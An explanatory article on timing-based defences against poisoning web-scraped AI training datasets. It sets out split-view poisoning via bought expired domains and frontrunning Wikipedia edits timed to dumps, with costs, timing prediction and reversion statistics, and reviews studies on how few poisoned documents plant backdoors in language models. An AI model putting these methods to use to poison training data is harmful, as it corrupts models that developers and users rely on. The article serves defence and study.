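# Timing-based defences against manipulation of web-scraped training datasets

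## How web datasets are collected, and why timing matters

Developers train large language models and image models on text and images from the public web. Web pages change, so the contents of a training dataset depend on when each page was copied. Data poisoning means putting malicious examples into training data to change how the trained model behaves. An attacker can do this by altering a page after a curator has listed it as good material or just before a curator copies it. Timing-based defences make both attacks harder. They include checking that content has not changed since the curator saw it, randomising or delaying when pages are copied, comparing versions of a page over time, and using the dates of the data in training.

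### From web page to training data

Most web text enters a dataset through a crawler, a program that visits web addresses one after another and saves what it receives. Common Crawl, a public archive of such crawls, is the usual source for language models. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, report that it supplies 97% of the documents available for Dolma 3, a recent open dataset, and 100% for two others, DCLM and FineWeb. Software then extracts the plain text from each page and drops menus and other boilerplate. Filters remove pages that break rules on length or repetition, are in the wrong language, or get a low score from a quality classifier.

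Web datasets reach the people who train models in one of two forms. One is a distributed dataset, a list of web addresses with labels or captions. Each user later downloads the content at those addresses. LAION-5B, for example, consists of five billion image addresses with their captions. The images would take up several hundred terabytes, and Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) give privacy and copyright as further reasons why maintainers publish only the list, in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*. Carlini's slides for a talk of the same name show part of such a list, in which one image address is paired with the caption "a very typical bus station".

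With a centralized dataset, the curator copies the content and publishes the copy. Wikipedia, the standard example, forbids crawlers to scrape its live site and instead publishes regular "dumps", which are snapshots (fixed copies taken at a given time) of the whole encyclopedia. Wikipedia supplied over 75% of the words in the training set of BERT, an early language model, but makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3. Common Crawl's releases are also centralized datasets.

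Two people who download the same distributed dataset a year apart may train on different images, but everyone who uses a given Wikipedia dump gets the same articles. Those articles include any vandalism present when the dump process reached each page.

### One timeline for both kinds of dataset

Three moments matter for every item in a dataset, and they define two durations. The notation follows Carlini and colleagues but omits the subscripts for individual pages.

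| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| t | the time at which the curator indexes the page (distributed dataset) or copies it (centralized dataset) |
| t′ | the later time at which a user downloads the data |
| t̂ | the time at which an attacker changes the page |
| Δ | detection time: how long moderators take to find and revert a malicious change |
| d | exposure time: how long a malicious change must stay in place to enter the dataset, d = t − t̂ |

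Split-view poisoning is an attack on distributed datasets in which events occur in the order t, t̂, t′. The curator visits an address, finds a harmless picture and lists it. Later, the attacker gains control of the address, for instance by buying an expired domain name, and puts a different picture there. People who downloaded the dataset before t̂ are safe, but everyone who downloads it afterwards receives the attacker's picture with the original caption. The attacker does not need to know when downloads will happen, because they keep control of the address until someone takes it away.

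Frontrunning poisoning is an attack on centralized datasets in which the attacker acts before the curator, so the order of events is t̂, t, t′. Anyone can edit a Wikipedia article, but editors revert much of the vandalism within minutes, so a malicious edit made at a random time would probably be gone before the next snapshot. An attacker who can predict t makes the edit shortly before it, and the snapshot then includes the malicious text. When editors later revert the edit, they repair the live page but don't change the snapshot.

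Suppose that the dump process copies an article at 14:00 and that moderators need 20 minutes to catch a bad edit. An edit made at 13:50 has an exposure time of 10 minutes, so it gets into the snapshot. An edit made at 13:30 would need to survive for 30 minutes, but moderators remove it at 13:50. The attack therefore succeeds when the edit time t̂ falls between t − Δ and t, where t is the time of the snapshot and Δ is the time moderators need. Carlini and colleagues conclude from this that a timing defence works when the exposure time d exceeds Δ.

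The attacker chooses when to edit a page, so a curator cannot directly control how long a malicious edit is up before the page is copied. The curator can make short-lived edits ineffective in two ways. One is to copy pages at times the attacker cannot predict, so that a malicious edit has to go in early and stay up throughout the period when copying might happen. The other is to copy the page, wait, and apply the moderators' corrections before releasing the data, so that the edit has to survive until the release.

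The principle has limits. Δ differs from page to page and is probably longest for obscure articles and for language editions with few moderators, so a margin that is ample on average can be too small for the pages a sensible attacker would choose. A change that no moderator recognises as malicious has no finite Δ. The inequality also does not help against split-view poisoning, because no moderator watches an address that the attacker owns. The defence against that attack is to check that the content downloaded at t′ matches what the curator saw at t, for example with a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of a file that changes if any bit of the file changes.

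Programmers know this kind of fault as "time-of-check time-of-use", listed as *CWE-367* in MITRE's public catalogue of software and hardware weaknesses. A program checks the state of a resource, but the resource changes before the program uses it, so the check no longer holds. CVE Find's *CWE-367 Detail* (2006) adds that the fault can affect security when an attacker can influence the resource between the check and the use. In the textbook case, a program confirms that a user may write to a file, the attacker swaps the file for another, and the program writes to the wrong place.

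Split-view poisoning fits this description closely. The check happens at t and the use at t′, though the gap may last for years, whereas a software attacker often has only a fraction of a second. Frontrunning fits less well because the data is copied first and moderators check it afterwards, too late to affect the copy. The defence against split-view poisoning is therefore to repeat the check at the time of use, while frontrunning calls for delaying the use until moderators have had time to check.

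### The attacker

Carlini and colleagues assume an attacker with modest skills and little money; their cost estimates run from $60 to $1,000. This attacker can change the content at a small number of addresses and knows which addresses the dataset contains, because the maintainer publishes the list. They assume that the maintainer, the curator and the download software are trustworthy, and that the attacker has no inside access to any of them. The attacker also cannot change captions or labels, or add or remove addresses in the dataset. They leave out stronger methods, such as breaking into websites or tampering with unencrypted network traffic, which would only make the attacks more successful.

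The threat model also assumes that users of distributed datasets do not verify that their download matches what the maintainer indexed, and that curators of centralized datasets need at least some time Δ to notice a malicious change. Hash checks remove the first assumption. Timing defences against frontrunning leave the second in place and schedule data collection to allow for the delay.

### How much poison an attacker needs

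Control over a few pages is dangerous only if that little data can change how a model behaves. Researchers used to state the amount an attacker needs as a percentage of the training data. Carlini and colleagues used a threshold of 0.01%, which came from earlier attacks on models that learn from images and captions, and noted that some attacks had succeeded with 0.001%. In their simulation, they replaced 1,000 images in a local copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the dataset, and left the captions unchanged. The model trained on this copy gave a chosen image the wrong label in 60% of attempts. Attacks meant to have a harmless image classified as unsafe for work succeeded more than 90% of the time.

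For language models, the usual figure was 0.1% of the pretraining data, the large body of text from which a model learns before its developers turn it into an assistant. Zhang and colleagues had shown in 2024 that manipulating this share was enough. A fixed percentage is reassuring for developers of large models, because these models train on more text and an attacker would have to manipulate more of it. A model with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) would typically train on about 260 billion tokens, or word fragments. An attacker would then need 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length used in later experiments.

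Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested the percentage assumption and found it wrong for a simple attack. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving the larger models proportionally more text, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data. For the two smaller sizes, they also halved and doubled the amount of clean text. They trained each configuration three times, for a total of 72 models. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. The aim was to create a backdoor, which is a behaviour that appears only when the trigger does. In this case, the model was meant to write gibberish after the trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise.

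At every model size, the attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250, even though the largest model had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training data. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a backdoor that made a partly trained model switch from English to German, and again when they poisoned fine-tuning, a later and much smaller round of training. They tentatively suggest that larger models learn more from each example, which offsets the dilution.

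Gibberish is easy to teach, and the study used it partly because it can be measured without further training. The study left open whether the backdoors would survive the later stages that produce an assistant, and whether more complicated behaviours need more documents. In the language-switching experiment, continued training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) partly answers this question by showing that 250 is not a general constant. It tested a harder behaviour, in which a model acting as a software agent runs a command chosen by the attacker, and measured success after a full course of clean later training. With 250 poisoned documents, the success rate was 0% at all three model sizes, the largest of which had 4 billion parameters. With 2,500, it was at most 1.4%, even though a single hit in 32 attempts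 counted as success. When the poisoned documents made up 0.1% of the data, the older figure, the most effective version of the attack succeeded about 92% of the time on the largest model. The tests with few documents were each run only once, so the small percentages are rough, but the zeros at 250 are consistent.

Fine-tuning experiments also support the view that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the dataset, though the threshold is higher. Across 161 runs on a 4-billion-parameter model in *SilentCall* (2026), no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, whatever the amount of clean data, and success became common from about 1,000. *Pick Your Poison* (2026) held the number of poisoned examples constant and varied only which examples they were, and success ranged from 3% to 80%. The figure of 250 therefore seems best read as the number needed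 for a very simple backdoor under favourable conditions.

The general decline in a model's quality on ordinary text, with no trigger involved, still depends on the percentage of training data that is poisoned. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) found that this decline grows roughly as a power of the poisoned share. Making a model worse overall therefore takes more poisoned data than a few well-timed edits can supply, so timing attacks are better suited to planting specific behaviours.

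For planted behaviours, the harder problem is often getting content into the dataset. Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the 250-document study, points out that an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer. Without that guarantee, the attacker depends on the inclusion probability, the chance that a piece of planted content ends up in the final training dataset. Graf and colleagues estimated it at 0.13% for comments posted on pages across the open web. The figure is low because most pages do not take comments and the filters discard most of those that do. At that rate, an attacker who wants 250 poisoned documents in the dataset has to try roughly 190,000 pages. Automated commenting can cover that many, in their judgement, but an attacker who knows which addresses a dataset will draw on, and when, can skip most of that work.

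## Content changed after indexing, and checking it with hashes

Split-view poisoning depends on addresses that a dataset still lists but that their original owners no longer control. Such addresses appear constantly because companies called registrars lease domain names for limited periods, and holders must pay to renew them. Some holders close down, lose interest or forget. Once the lease lapses, anyone can lease the name.

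Most maintainers don't update a dataset's list after publishing it, so the list stays the same when the content at a listed address changes. Carlini and colleagues explain the misunderstanding in terms of the C programming language, saying that people treat such a dataset as a pointer to constant data when it is a constant pointer to data that can change. Criminals already exploit lapsed domain names for other purposes. They have taken over the former domains of closed banks, and domains from which other websites were still loading code, to spread malware or steal user data.

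An attacker who keeps paying a domain's annual fee can affect every later download. The captions are fixed, but the attacker can choose which domains to buy. To keep costs low, an attacker looks for cheap domains that host many of the listed images. An attacker with a particular aim looks for domains whose images have captions containing words relevant to that aim.

### How much of each dataset was for sale

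In May and August 2022, Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain name in ten image datasets, each time from data centres in two locations. They counted a domain as expired only if all four lookups returned a "no such name" response, and as buyable only if a registrar was also selling it in August 2022. This rule excluded names held by squatters, who buy lapsed names for resale, because buying from them is slow and often expensive. The researchers then ranked the buyable domains by images per dollar and calculated what share of each dataset the first $1,000 would buy. The revised version of their paper adds three datasets released in 2023, after the first version.

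| Dataset | Released | Images (millions) | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.10 | 4.51% | at least 0.61% |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 | 3.70% | at least 0.17% |
| Conceptual Captions 3M | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | at least 0.08% |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 | 1.19% | at least 0.12% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | at least 0.05% |
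| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | at least 0.10% |
| LAION-1B-nolang | 2022 | 1,272 | 0.37% | at least 0.02% |
| LAION-2B-multi | 2022 | 2,266 | 0.55% | at least 0.02% |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | at least 0.01% |
| OBELISC | 2023 | 353 | 0.09% | at least 0.01% |
| Falcon RefinedWeb | 2023 | 276 | 0.24% | at least 0.02% |
| MMC4-FF | 2023 | 375 | 0.14% | at least 0.01% |

The last column gives minimum figures, partly because the researchers asked for the prices of only the top 10,000 domains in each dataset. Older datasets have generally lost more of their domains, so an attacker can buy a larger share of them. The percentages can mislead because the datasets differ so much in size. In PubFig, a small collection of celebrity photographs, 0.32% is about 190 images, while 0.05% of LAION-400M is about 200,000.

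A much smaller budget would have been enough for many attacks. At Google Domains' prices in July 2023, controlling 0.01% of any of these datasets cost no more than $60 a year. For LAION-400M, 0.01% is about 41,000 images.

COYO-700M was already vulnerable when it was released on 30 August 2022. Carlini and colleagues, who were writing their paper at the time, checked it that day and found that an attacker with $1,000 could have bought the domains behind 0.1% of its images, or roughly 750,000. The maintainers had taken nearly a year to collect the list, and some of the domains they visited early on had expired before they finished. The risk begins when the maintainer visits a page, so people who download a dataset soon after its release are not necessarily safe.

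Later measurements show how quickly listed images disappear, though they do not repeat the purchase test. *Towards More Realistic Membership Inference Attacks on Large Diffusion Models* (2023) reports that about 10% of the LAION-5B links tested were dead. In *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions*, Oh, Park and colleagues (2026) give a more detailed breakdown for DataComp, a 2023 collection of image addresses. By 3 April 2026 they had tried 371.8 million addresses and obtained a file from 76.1% of them. Servers refused access in 6.5% of cases and reported the file missing in 6.4%. A server still answered at these addresses, so the domains had probably not lapsed. For another 2.9%, or 10.9 million addresses, the domain name did not resolve to any server.

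That 2.9% is the closest recent equivalent to the 2022 count of expired domains, and it is higher than the figure for any of the large datasets in the table. It is weaker evidence, though, because a single failed lookup during a huge download can be a temporary fault, and Oh and colleagues did not check whether any of the names were for sale. Carlini and colleagues required four failures over three months to rule out temporary faults. The newer figures suggest that the supply of lapsed domains has not run out, but they do not show how much of the dataset $1,000 would buy today.

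Dead links also increase the attacker's share of the downloaded dataset. An attacker's server answers every request, while about a quarter of the other addresses return nothing. At the DataComp success rate of 76.1%, the share of poisoned images would be about 1.3 times as large as in the published list.

### Counting the people who still download

An expired domain is useful to an attacker only if people still request its images. By 2022 several of these datasets were years old, and research groups could have been sharing copies they had made earlier. To check whether people were still requesting the images, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains for each of the ten original datasets. They chose the three buyable domains that had hosted the most images and picked another three at random. From August 2022 they ran a server at these domains and logged every request. They did not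 poison any data, because the server answered each image request with a "not found" error and standard download tools skipped the image.

The server received about 15 million requests a month, and the researchers had to separate the dataset downloads from search engines and other traffic. They counted an IP address (the number that identifies a computer or network online) as having downloaded a dataset if it passed two tests. It had to request at least 90% of the dataset's images on the purchased domains, including at least one from each of the six, and at least half of all its requests to those domains had to be for images in the dataset. For Conceptual Captions 3M, 64 of the 2,401 IP addresses that sent requests in a month passed both tests. The order of the requests gave further confirmation, because the dataset's list of images is in random order and a visitor who requests them in exactly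 that order must be working from the list.

By this count, people downloaded Conceptual Captions 3M at least 29 times a month, LAION-400M at least 10 times and LAION-1B-nolang at least twice. In total the researchers could have poisoned more than 800 downloads. The paper gives the logging period as twelve months in one place and six in another, so the annual rate is uncertain by a factor of two. The tests would also miss downloads spread over several IP addresses and downloads of smaller collections such as LAION-Aesthetics, which draw on part of a larger LAION list.

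People are still interested in this kind of dataset. In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) studied CommonPool, a distributed dataset of 12.8 billion images and captions from which DataComp's smaller datasets come. Hugging Face, which hosts the list, recorded half a million downloads of the DataComp datasets in October 2024 alone. Many of the people who downloaded them may never have fetched the images, so this number is not comparable with the 2022 counts of complete downloads.

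About 77% of the requests in the 2022 study carried the browser description built into img2dataset, the most popular tool for downloading image lists. A check added to this one program would therefore reach most users. But an attacker's server could also read the description before it answers, then send the poisoned image only to dataset downloaders and show everyone else a normal page.

### What a thousand replaced images did

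Earlier researchers had poisoned models trained on about 3 million images, and had controlled both the images and the captions. Carlini and colleagues tested whether an attack would still work on a dataset more than 100 times larger when the attacker could not change the captions. They used OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP. It learns from captioned images to place pictures and text in a common mathematical space, so that a picture of an apple is near the word "apple". It classifies a new picture by picking the nearest label.

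The first attack was meant to make the model mislabel a chosen picture. The researchers picked ten labels from ImageNet, a standard set of 1,000 image categories. For a label such as "apple", they found 1,000 entries in LAION-400M that had the word in the caption and an image hosted on a domain that could be bought. In their own copy of the dataset, they replaced all 1,000 images with one unrelated picture, so the model was trained on that picture with 1,000 captions containing "apple". The domains for all ten labels would have cost no more than $1,000.

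The second attack aimed to make a safety filter block ten harmless pictures. The filter comes with the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.4 and flags any picture that lies too close to a list of forbidden concepts in CLIP's space. This time the researchers substituted each picture for 1,000 images labelled unsafe in the dataset's records, again within a budget of $1,000.

Training such a model is expensive, so they ran both attacks in a single training run of 32 passes through the data. The success rates of 60% for mislabelling and 90% for the filter are therefore rough, since each is based on ten targets and both come from one trained model. Each target had up to 1,000 replaced images, but the run included those for all 20 targets, up to 20,000 images or about 0.005% of the dataset. Still, the experiment showed that an attacker who can buy domains with suitable captions does not need to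 write any.

The simulated attack used 1,000 identical copies of a picture. A developer who removes duplicate images before training would probably delete nearly all of them. An attacker could avoid this by making each copy slightly different, but the experiment did not test whether that would weaken the attack's effect.

### Checking each file against its hash

The defence that Carlini and colleagues recommend is an ordinary integrity check:

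1. At time t, the maintainer downloads the image x and computes its hash h = H(x). H is a cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256, which turns any file into a 256-bit number.
2. The maintainer publishes the hash next to the address and the caption.
3. At time t′, the user's download program fetches whatever is now at the address, x′, and computes H(x′).
4. If H(x′) equals h, the program keeps the image. Otherwise it discards it.

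Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same SHA-256 hash as a given file, so the attacker's image fails the hash check. The check works equally well however the content changed, whether someone hacked the website, pressured its owner or tampered with the image on its way to the user.

Hashes protect a dataset only if they cover the right content and someone checks them. LAION-5B came with hashes of the text of each address and caption, which cannot detect a changed image. FaceScrub and PubFig both published hashes of their images but no official download program, so users relied on scripts written by others. Carlini and colleagues examined the six most popular scripts for each dataset and found only one per dataset that could verify hashes. The PubFig script did so only if the user ran a separate program. The researchers have since added an optional check to img2dataset,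 and six of the datasets now publish suitable hashes.

The maintainer also has to compute the hash from a clean copy, before any attack, and may already be too late. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) describes how curators take addresses and captions from an archive of old web pages and only then download the images, by which time an owner may have replaced some of them. CommonPool's curators used archives from 2014 to 2022. If a domain changed hands between the archive's visit and the curators' download, the maintainer would be hashing the new owner's image. Hashes that a maintainer adds years after release likewise protect users only against later changes, and a maintainer who did not keep the original files cannot tell which images had already changed.

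Finally, the user has to trust the list. An attacker who took over a maintainer's account could publish a poisoned image with a matching hash, and the check would pass.

### The cost in lost images

Websites often change their images for innocent reasons, and the changed images then fail the hash check. Sites compress images again to save bandwidth, crop them to fit a new layout, or upload sharper versions.

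Carlini and colleagues measured the loss on Conceptual Captions 3M, for which they had the original files from a 2018 download. When they downloaded the same 3.3 million addresses in 2023, 2.9 million still returned an image, but only 1.1 million of these matched the original hash. Link decay had removed about 12% of the dataset in five years, and a strict hash check would have discarded the 1.8 million changed images, or 62% of what was left.

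Almost all of that loss would have been needless, since the researchers looked for signs of real attacks on this dataset and found none. The loss is probably not random. If a large image host recompresses its archive, all of its images stop matching their hashes at once, while an abandoned site may serve the same files for years. Keeping only matching images would therefore leave a larger share from neglected sites and a smaller share from busy platforms. The experiment did not train a model on the remaining third, so the effect on model quality is unknown.

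This drawback was central to a disagreement during the paper's peer review for the 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. The reviewers accepted the paper mainly for its measurements and for showing that the attacks are practical, but they objected that the attack works "only in situations where standard integrity protection measures are absent". They thought it exposed no fundamental flaw in any established security mechanism and no neglected type of vulnerability.

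Carlini and colleagues agreed with the description but not with the conclusion. They replied that these situations include "every large scale dataset ever released in the last decade", and that three more datasets had appeared without hashes after they first made their paper public. They compared the attack to SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands into a web form. A complete defence has long been known, but SQL injection remains dangerous because many programmers don't use it. They also argued that maintainers have a reason to avoid hashes. Checking them shrinks Conceptual Captions 3M to a third of its original size, and the maintainers of LAION-400M made the check optional because many users care more about accuracy than security.

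The last argument seems the strongest, and it weakens the comparison with SQL injection, which programmers can prevent with almost no effort. Hash checks are standard for software packages because a given version is never supposed to change, so a mismatch nearly always indicates a problem. Web images do change, and the changes that cause mismatches are nearly always harmless. The reviewers were right that the mechanism is familiar, but the standard remedy does not suit web images very well.

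### Hashes that tolerate small changes

Perceptual hashes are meant to ignore harmless edits. *Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images* (2025) describes how the simpler kinds work. A program converts the image to black and white, divides it into squares and records the shading of each square in a short string of bits. Recompressing the image hardly affects the shading, so the hash stays nearly the same. But cropping shifts the image against the grid, which can change the hash a great deal.

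The program compares two images by counting the bits that differ between their hashes, and accepts a match if the share is below some threshold. Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks*, cite earlier findings that ordinary edits often change fewer than 10% of the bits, while most pairs of different images differ in more than 30%. With a 10% threshold, a dataset would presumably recover many of the 1.8 million images that failed the strict check. COYO-700M includes a hash of this kind.

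This tolerance is also a weakness, because many files have nearly the same perceptual hash and an attacker can search for a useful one. They start from the picture they want the model to learn and gradually adjust its pixels until its hash is close enough to the published one. Carlini and colleagues therefore concluded that perceptual hashes would not meaningfully prevent split-view poisoning. Some attackers would not need to forge a match, because poisoning methods that rely on tiny changes to the original picture produce files that a perceptual hash check is designed to accept.

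Madden and colleagues reached a more reassuring result about forged matches. They tested three systems that companies use to detect illegal images: Microsoft's PhotoDNA, Meta's PDQ and Apple's NeuralHash. Starting from 100 ordinary images, they tried to bring each one's hash within 10% of a chosen target without distorting the picture much, and every attempt failed. Earlier attacks that they cite had succeeded 83% of the time against PhotoDNA, using 2 million queries, and 100% of the time against PDQ, using 600,000. But those attacks allowed more distortion and accepted hashes that differed from the target in up to 30% of the bits.

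The failed attacks are weak evidence about how well perceptual hashes would hold up in a public dataset, because the test conditions favoured the defender. The attacker could only submit images and see their hashes, with at most 5,000 tries per image. Those limits make sense for a company that keeps its system secret, but a dataset maintainer cannot keep the hash function secret because every user needs it to check their download. An attacker can study the function and run it on their own computer as often as they like. They can probably accept more distortion as well, since nobody is going to look at one picture among hundreds of millions.

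More recent work on sturdier hashes mostly addresses attackers who alter a picture so that it no longer matches its own hash, as someone spreading illegal images would. A dataset instead needs assurance that a different picture will not match. *Double Down on Defense* (2026) tests eight perceptual hash systems, including NeuralHash, against attackers who want to avoid a match and who know the hash function, the threshold and the defence. It also tests 2,000 random pairs of unrelated images, but this measures accidental matches, not deliberate ones. Part of its method adjusts images before publication, which the maintainer of an address list cannot do because they don't control the images.

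A stricter kind of tolerance may be possible. *Property-Preserving Hashing for $\ell_1$-Distance Predicates* (2025) presents a hash that tests whether the sum of the pixel differences between two images is below a fixed limit. A dataset could use such a hash to accept light recompression and reject larger changes. It would still reject cropped and resized images, which are among the most common changes, and a small change within the limit could still carry poison. The paper is about attacks on image recognition and does not test the method on datasets. Carlini and colleagues left near-duplicate checks to future research, which has not yet produced one that keeps most of the data and withstands an attacker.

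### Storing the images, or checking them sooner

The simplest way to prevent split-view poisoning is for the maintainer to store and distribute the images directly. Every user then gets the same files, even if the original domain expires or its server recompresses an image. YFCC100M, an older collection, is distributed this way. Size and copyright make this difficult for LAION-5B.

Some newer datasets avoid the copyright problem by using only images that anyone may store and share. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) points out that link decay in LAION datasets makes poisoning possible, and presents CommonCatalog, a collection of openly licensed images. *Public Domain 12M* (2024) does the same with public domain images. It gives link decay as one reason, citing a Pew Research finding that about 38% of the web pages that existed in 2013 were inaccessible a decade later. Another reason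 it gives is fairness to the original hosts, often public institutions, which otherwise pay for the bandwidth each time someone downloads the dataset.

These collections are small by comparison. CommonCatalog and Public Domain 12M supply about 27 million images to the captioned collection that Oh and colleagues released in 2026, around half a percent of the number listed in LAION-5B. Open licences do not yet provide enough images for a developer who wants billions.

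Storing copies also makes the maintainer responsible for them. Hong and colleagues report that the LAION-5B maintainers withdrew their dataset in December 2023, after a researcher found links to child sexual abuse material in it, and released a version without those links the following August. A maintainer who had stored the images would have been distributing the material directly. Stored copies also raise a privacy problem. If someone takes a photograph of themselves off the web, an address list stops supplying it to new users, but a stored copy keeps circulating until the maintainer removes it.

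Anyone who does distribute files can build the hash check into the way people request them. *ScatSpotter* (2024), a small dataset of photographs for training dog-waste detectors, uses content addressing. The identifier that a user requests is derived from a hash of the content, so a changed file has a different identifier and cannot replace the old one unnoticed. An ordinary web address identifies only a location, and its owner can change what is stored there.

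The other option is to keep the address list and shorten the time between t and t′. A maintainer can revisit the addresses regularly and publish an updated list, so that fewer domains have lapsed by the time a user downloads the images. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency, the FBI and partner agencies, recommends this in addition to hashes. It advises curators to scrape their own datasets periodically, look for changes, and either remove changed items or flag them for review.

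Updating the hashes would let users keep many harmless images that have changed. If a site recompressed a picture in 2020 and the maintainer recorded the new hash in 2021, a user in 2023 could keep it. But the maintainer has to decide whether each changed image is acceptable, and nobody can check millions of them by hand. Recording new hashes automatically would also approve an attacker's picture, which would then pass the hash check. Removing all changed images would be safe, but would discard the harmless ones, as the strict check does. A maintainer could compromise by accepting changed images only where the domain has kept the same owner, since the cheapest form of the attack requires buying the domain.

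Repeated visits have two further limits. An attacker who can recognise the maintainer's crawler could serve it the original picture and everyone else a poisoned one, although a user who checks hashes would still detect the change. There is also always some gap between the maintainer's last visit and a user's download, as there was for COYO-700M on its first day.

Developers who only want a complete download may check for the wrong fault. *Theia* (2026) describes a program for fetching images from Incidents1M, a dataset of disaster photographs that users still receive as a list of URLs. The program saves each file under its final name only after checking that it has arrived intact, and replaces any dead link with another from the 1.7 million remaining. This keeps out incomplete files and error pages. But an attacker's image would also arrive intact from a working server, so only a comparison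 with the original would reveal it.

### Public logs

All the checks so far assume that the maintainer is honest and gives everyone the same list. Carlini and colleagues suggest relaxing this assumption with public logs, modelled on certificate transparency. Web browsers rely on certificates to confirm that a site is genuine, and a few hundred organisations can issue them. Under certificate transparency, each new certificate goes into a public log that anyone can add to but nobody can quietly delete from. If an organisation issues a false certificate for a bank, the bank can find it in the log.

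A dataset log would contain the address, caption and hash of every image. Each company could compare its list with the log, so someone who broke into the maintainer's account could no longer send a poisoned list to one company and a clean list to everyone else. Outsiders could also check the entries and report wrong captions or expired domains. Carlini and colleagues would extend the idea to the download programs, so that nobody could give selected users a malicious version.

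*Atlas* (2025) proposes a working design along these lines for datasets, trained models and the steps between them. Producers sign a record of each item and submit it to a log structured as a Merkle tree. The log hashes each record, then hashes those hashes in pairs, repeating until a single hash remains at the top. Changing any record changes the top hash, so two people can confirm that they have the same billion records by comparing one short number. When one stage of development builds on another, Atlas includes the earlier tree's top hash in the later tree, so an auditor can trace a model back to its data.

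A log of this kind makes tampering visible but cannot detect content that was already malicious when it was indexed. If the maintainer indexed an image after an attacker had bought the domain, the log would record the attacker's image, and every user would receive the same poisoned image. The log also does not solve the problem of the 1.8 million harmless images that fail a strict check. It lets users rely on the published hashes even if they do not fully trust the person who published them.

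## Edits timed to land just before a snapshot

Hash checks and public logs do not protect against frontrunning poisoning, because the malicious text is already in the dump when Wikipedia publishes it. The risk depends on how accurately an outsider can predict when the dump process will reach an article and how long moderators take to revert a bad edit.

Carlini and colleagues estimated both for Wikipedia as it worked in 2021 and 2022. Planting vandalism and timing its removal would have measured moderation most accurately, but they considered that unethical, so they made no edits and worked only from published dumps and edit histories. They also told researchers at Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, about the weakness, and those researchers acknowledged it before the paper came out.

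Many datasets include whatever text is in the dumps. WikiText, a collection for training and testing language models, consists entirely of Wikipedia text, as does 1.5% of the Pile, a larger and more varied collection. Users have downloaded WikiQA, a question-answering dataset built on Wikipedia, more than 30,000 times. If a dump contained a false statement that was extracted into DBpedia, a database of facts from the dumps, DBpedia would return it to anyone who queried that fact.

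However, a poisoned dump affects only the people who use it, and the next one will normally contain the repaired article. An attacker who does not know which dump a developer will choose has to repeat the edits before each one or hope the developer picks a poisoned one.

### Why the copying time was predictable

In 2022, Wikimedia began a new dump of English Wikipedia on the 1st and 20th of each month. The copying took nearly a day, so knowing only the start date would not have helped an attacker much. An edit made just as the dump began, to an article near the end of the queue, would have had to survive for most of a day before being copied.

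The order of copying gave a much better clue. Every Wikipedia article has a numerical ID. The dump software split the articles into blocks by ID and assigned each block to a worker, a program that ran in parallel with the others. Each worker copied its articles from the lowest ID to the highest at a nearly constant speed.

Carlini and colleagues showed this pattern by plotting the edits around the 1 June 2022 dump by article ID and time. Within each block, the boundary between included and missed edits rose steadily, then dropped back at the start of the next block, forming a sawtooth. An edit to an article late in a block could therefore be included even though an earlier edit to another article had missed the dump.

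The workers kept roughly the same pace from one dump to the next, so an article's delay after the start of one dump was a good guide to its delay in the following one:

**predicted copying time = start of this dump + (copying time in the last dump − start of the last dump)**

A worker that reached an article 9 hours and 10 minutes into the last dump would probably reach it at about the same point in the next. Wikimedia published each dump's start time and live statistics on its progress. It did not publish when each article was copied, but the edit histories made it possible to estimate this afterwards. A worker must have copied an article after the last edit included in the dump and before the first edit missing from it. Those two edits were often days apart, but workers copied articles in a fixed order, so edits to neighbouring articles narrowed the range.

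This method had two sources of error. The estimate of when a worker had copied an article in the earlier dump was off by at most 27 minutes on average. Projecting that estimate onto the next dump added an error of up to about 30 minutes in most cases. The projected time was usually too late because the dumps were getting slightly faster. Carlini and colleagues added the two errors and concluded that an attacker could, on average, time an edit to within an hour of when the article was actually copied.

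The features that made this possible have legitimate uses. Going through articles by ID is a simple way to make sure the workers cover each one once, and a public schedule helps people who rely on the dumps. But predicting when an article will be saved requires a stable order, so one of the main proposed defences is to randomise it.

### How long bad edits stay up

To measure reversion times, Carlini and colleagues collected every edit to English Wikipedia from January 2021 to June 2022. Editors who undo someone's work usually leave a comment such as "rv", short for "revert". The researchers listed such expressions and counted an edit as a reversion if its comment contained one. They assumed that each reversion undid the edit immediately before it, and took the time between the two as the reversion time.

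| Time since the bad edit | Share of reversions that took longer |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | about 50% |
| 30 minutes | about 35% |
| 1 hour | about 32% |
| 1 day | about 10% |

Half of the reversions came within five minutes, but a bad edit that had lasted 30 minutes had about a 90% chance of lasting another 30. An attacker whose timing was off by an hour therefore did not do much worse than one who was off by half an hour. This also means that a defence that makes the copying time uncertain by only an hour or so would achieve little.

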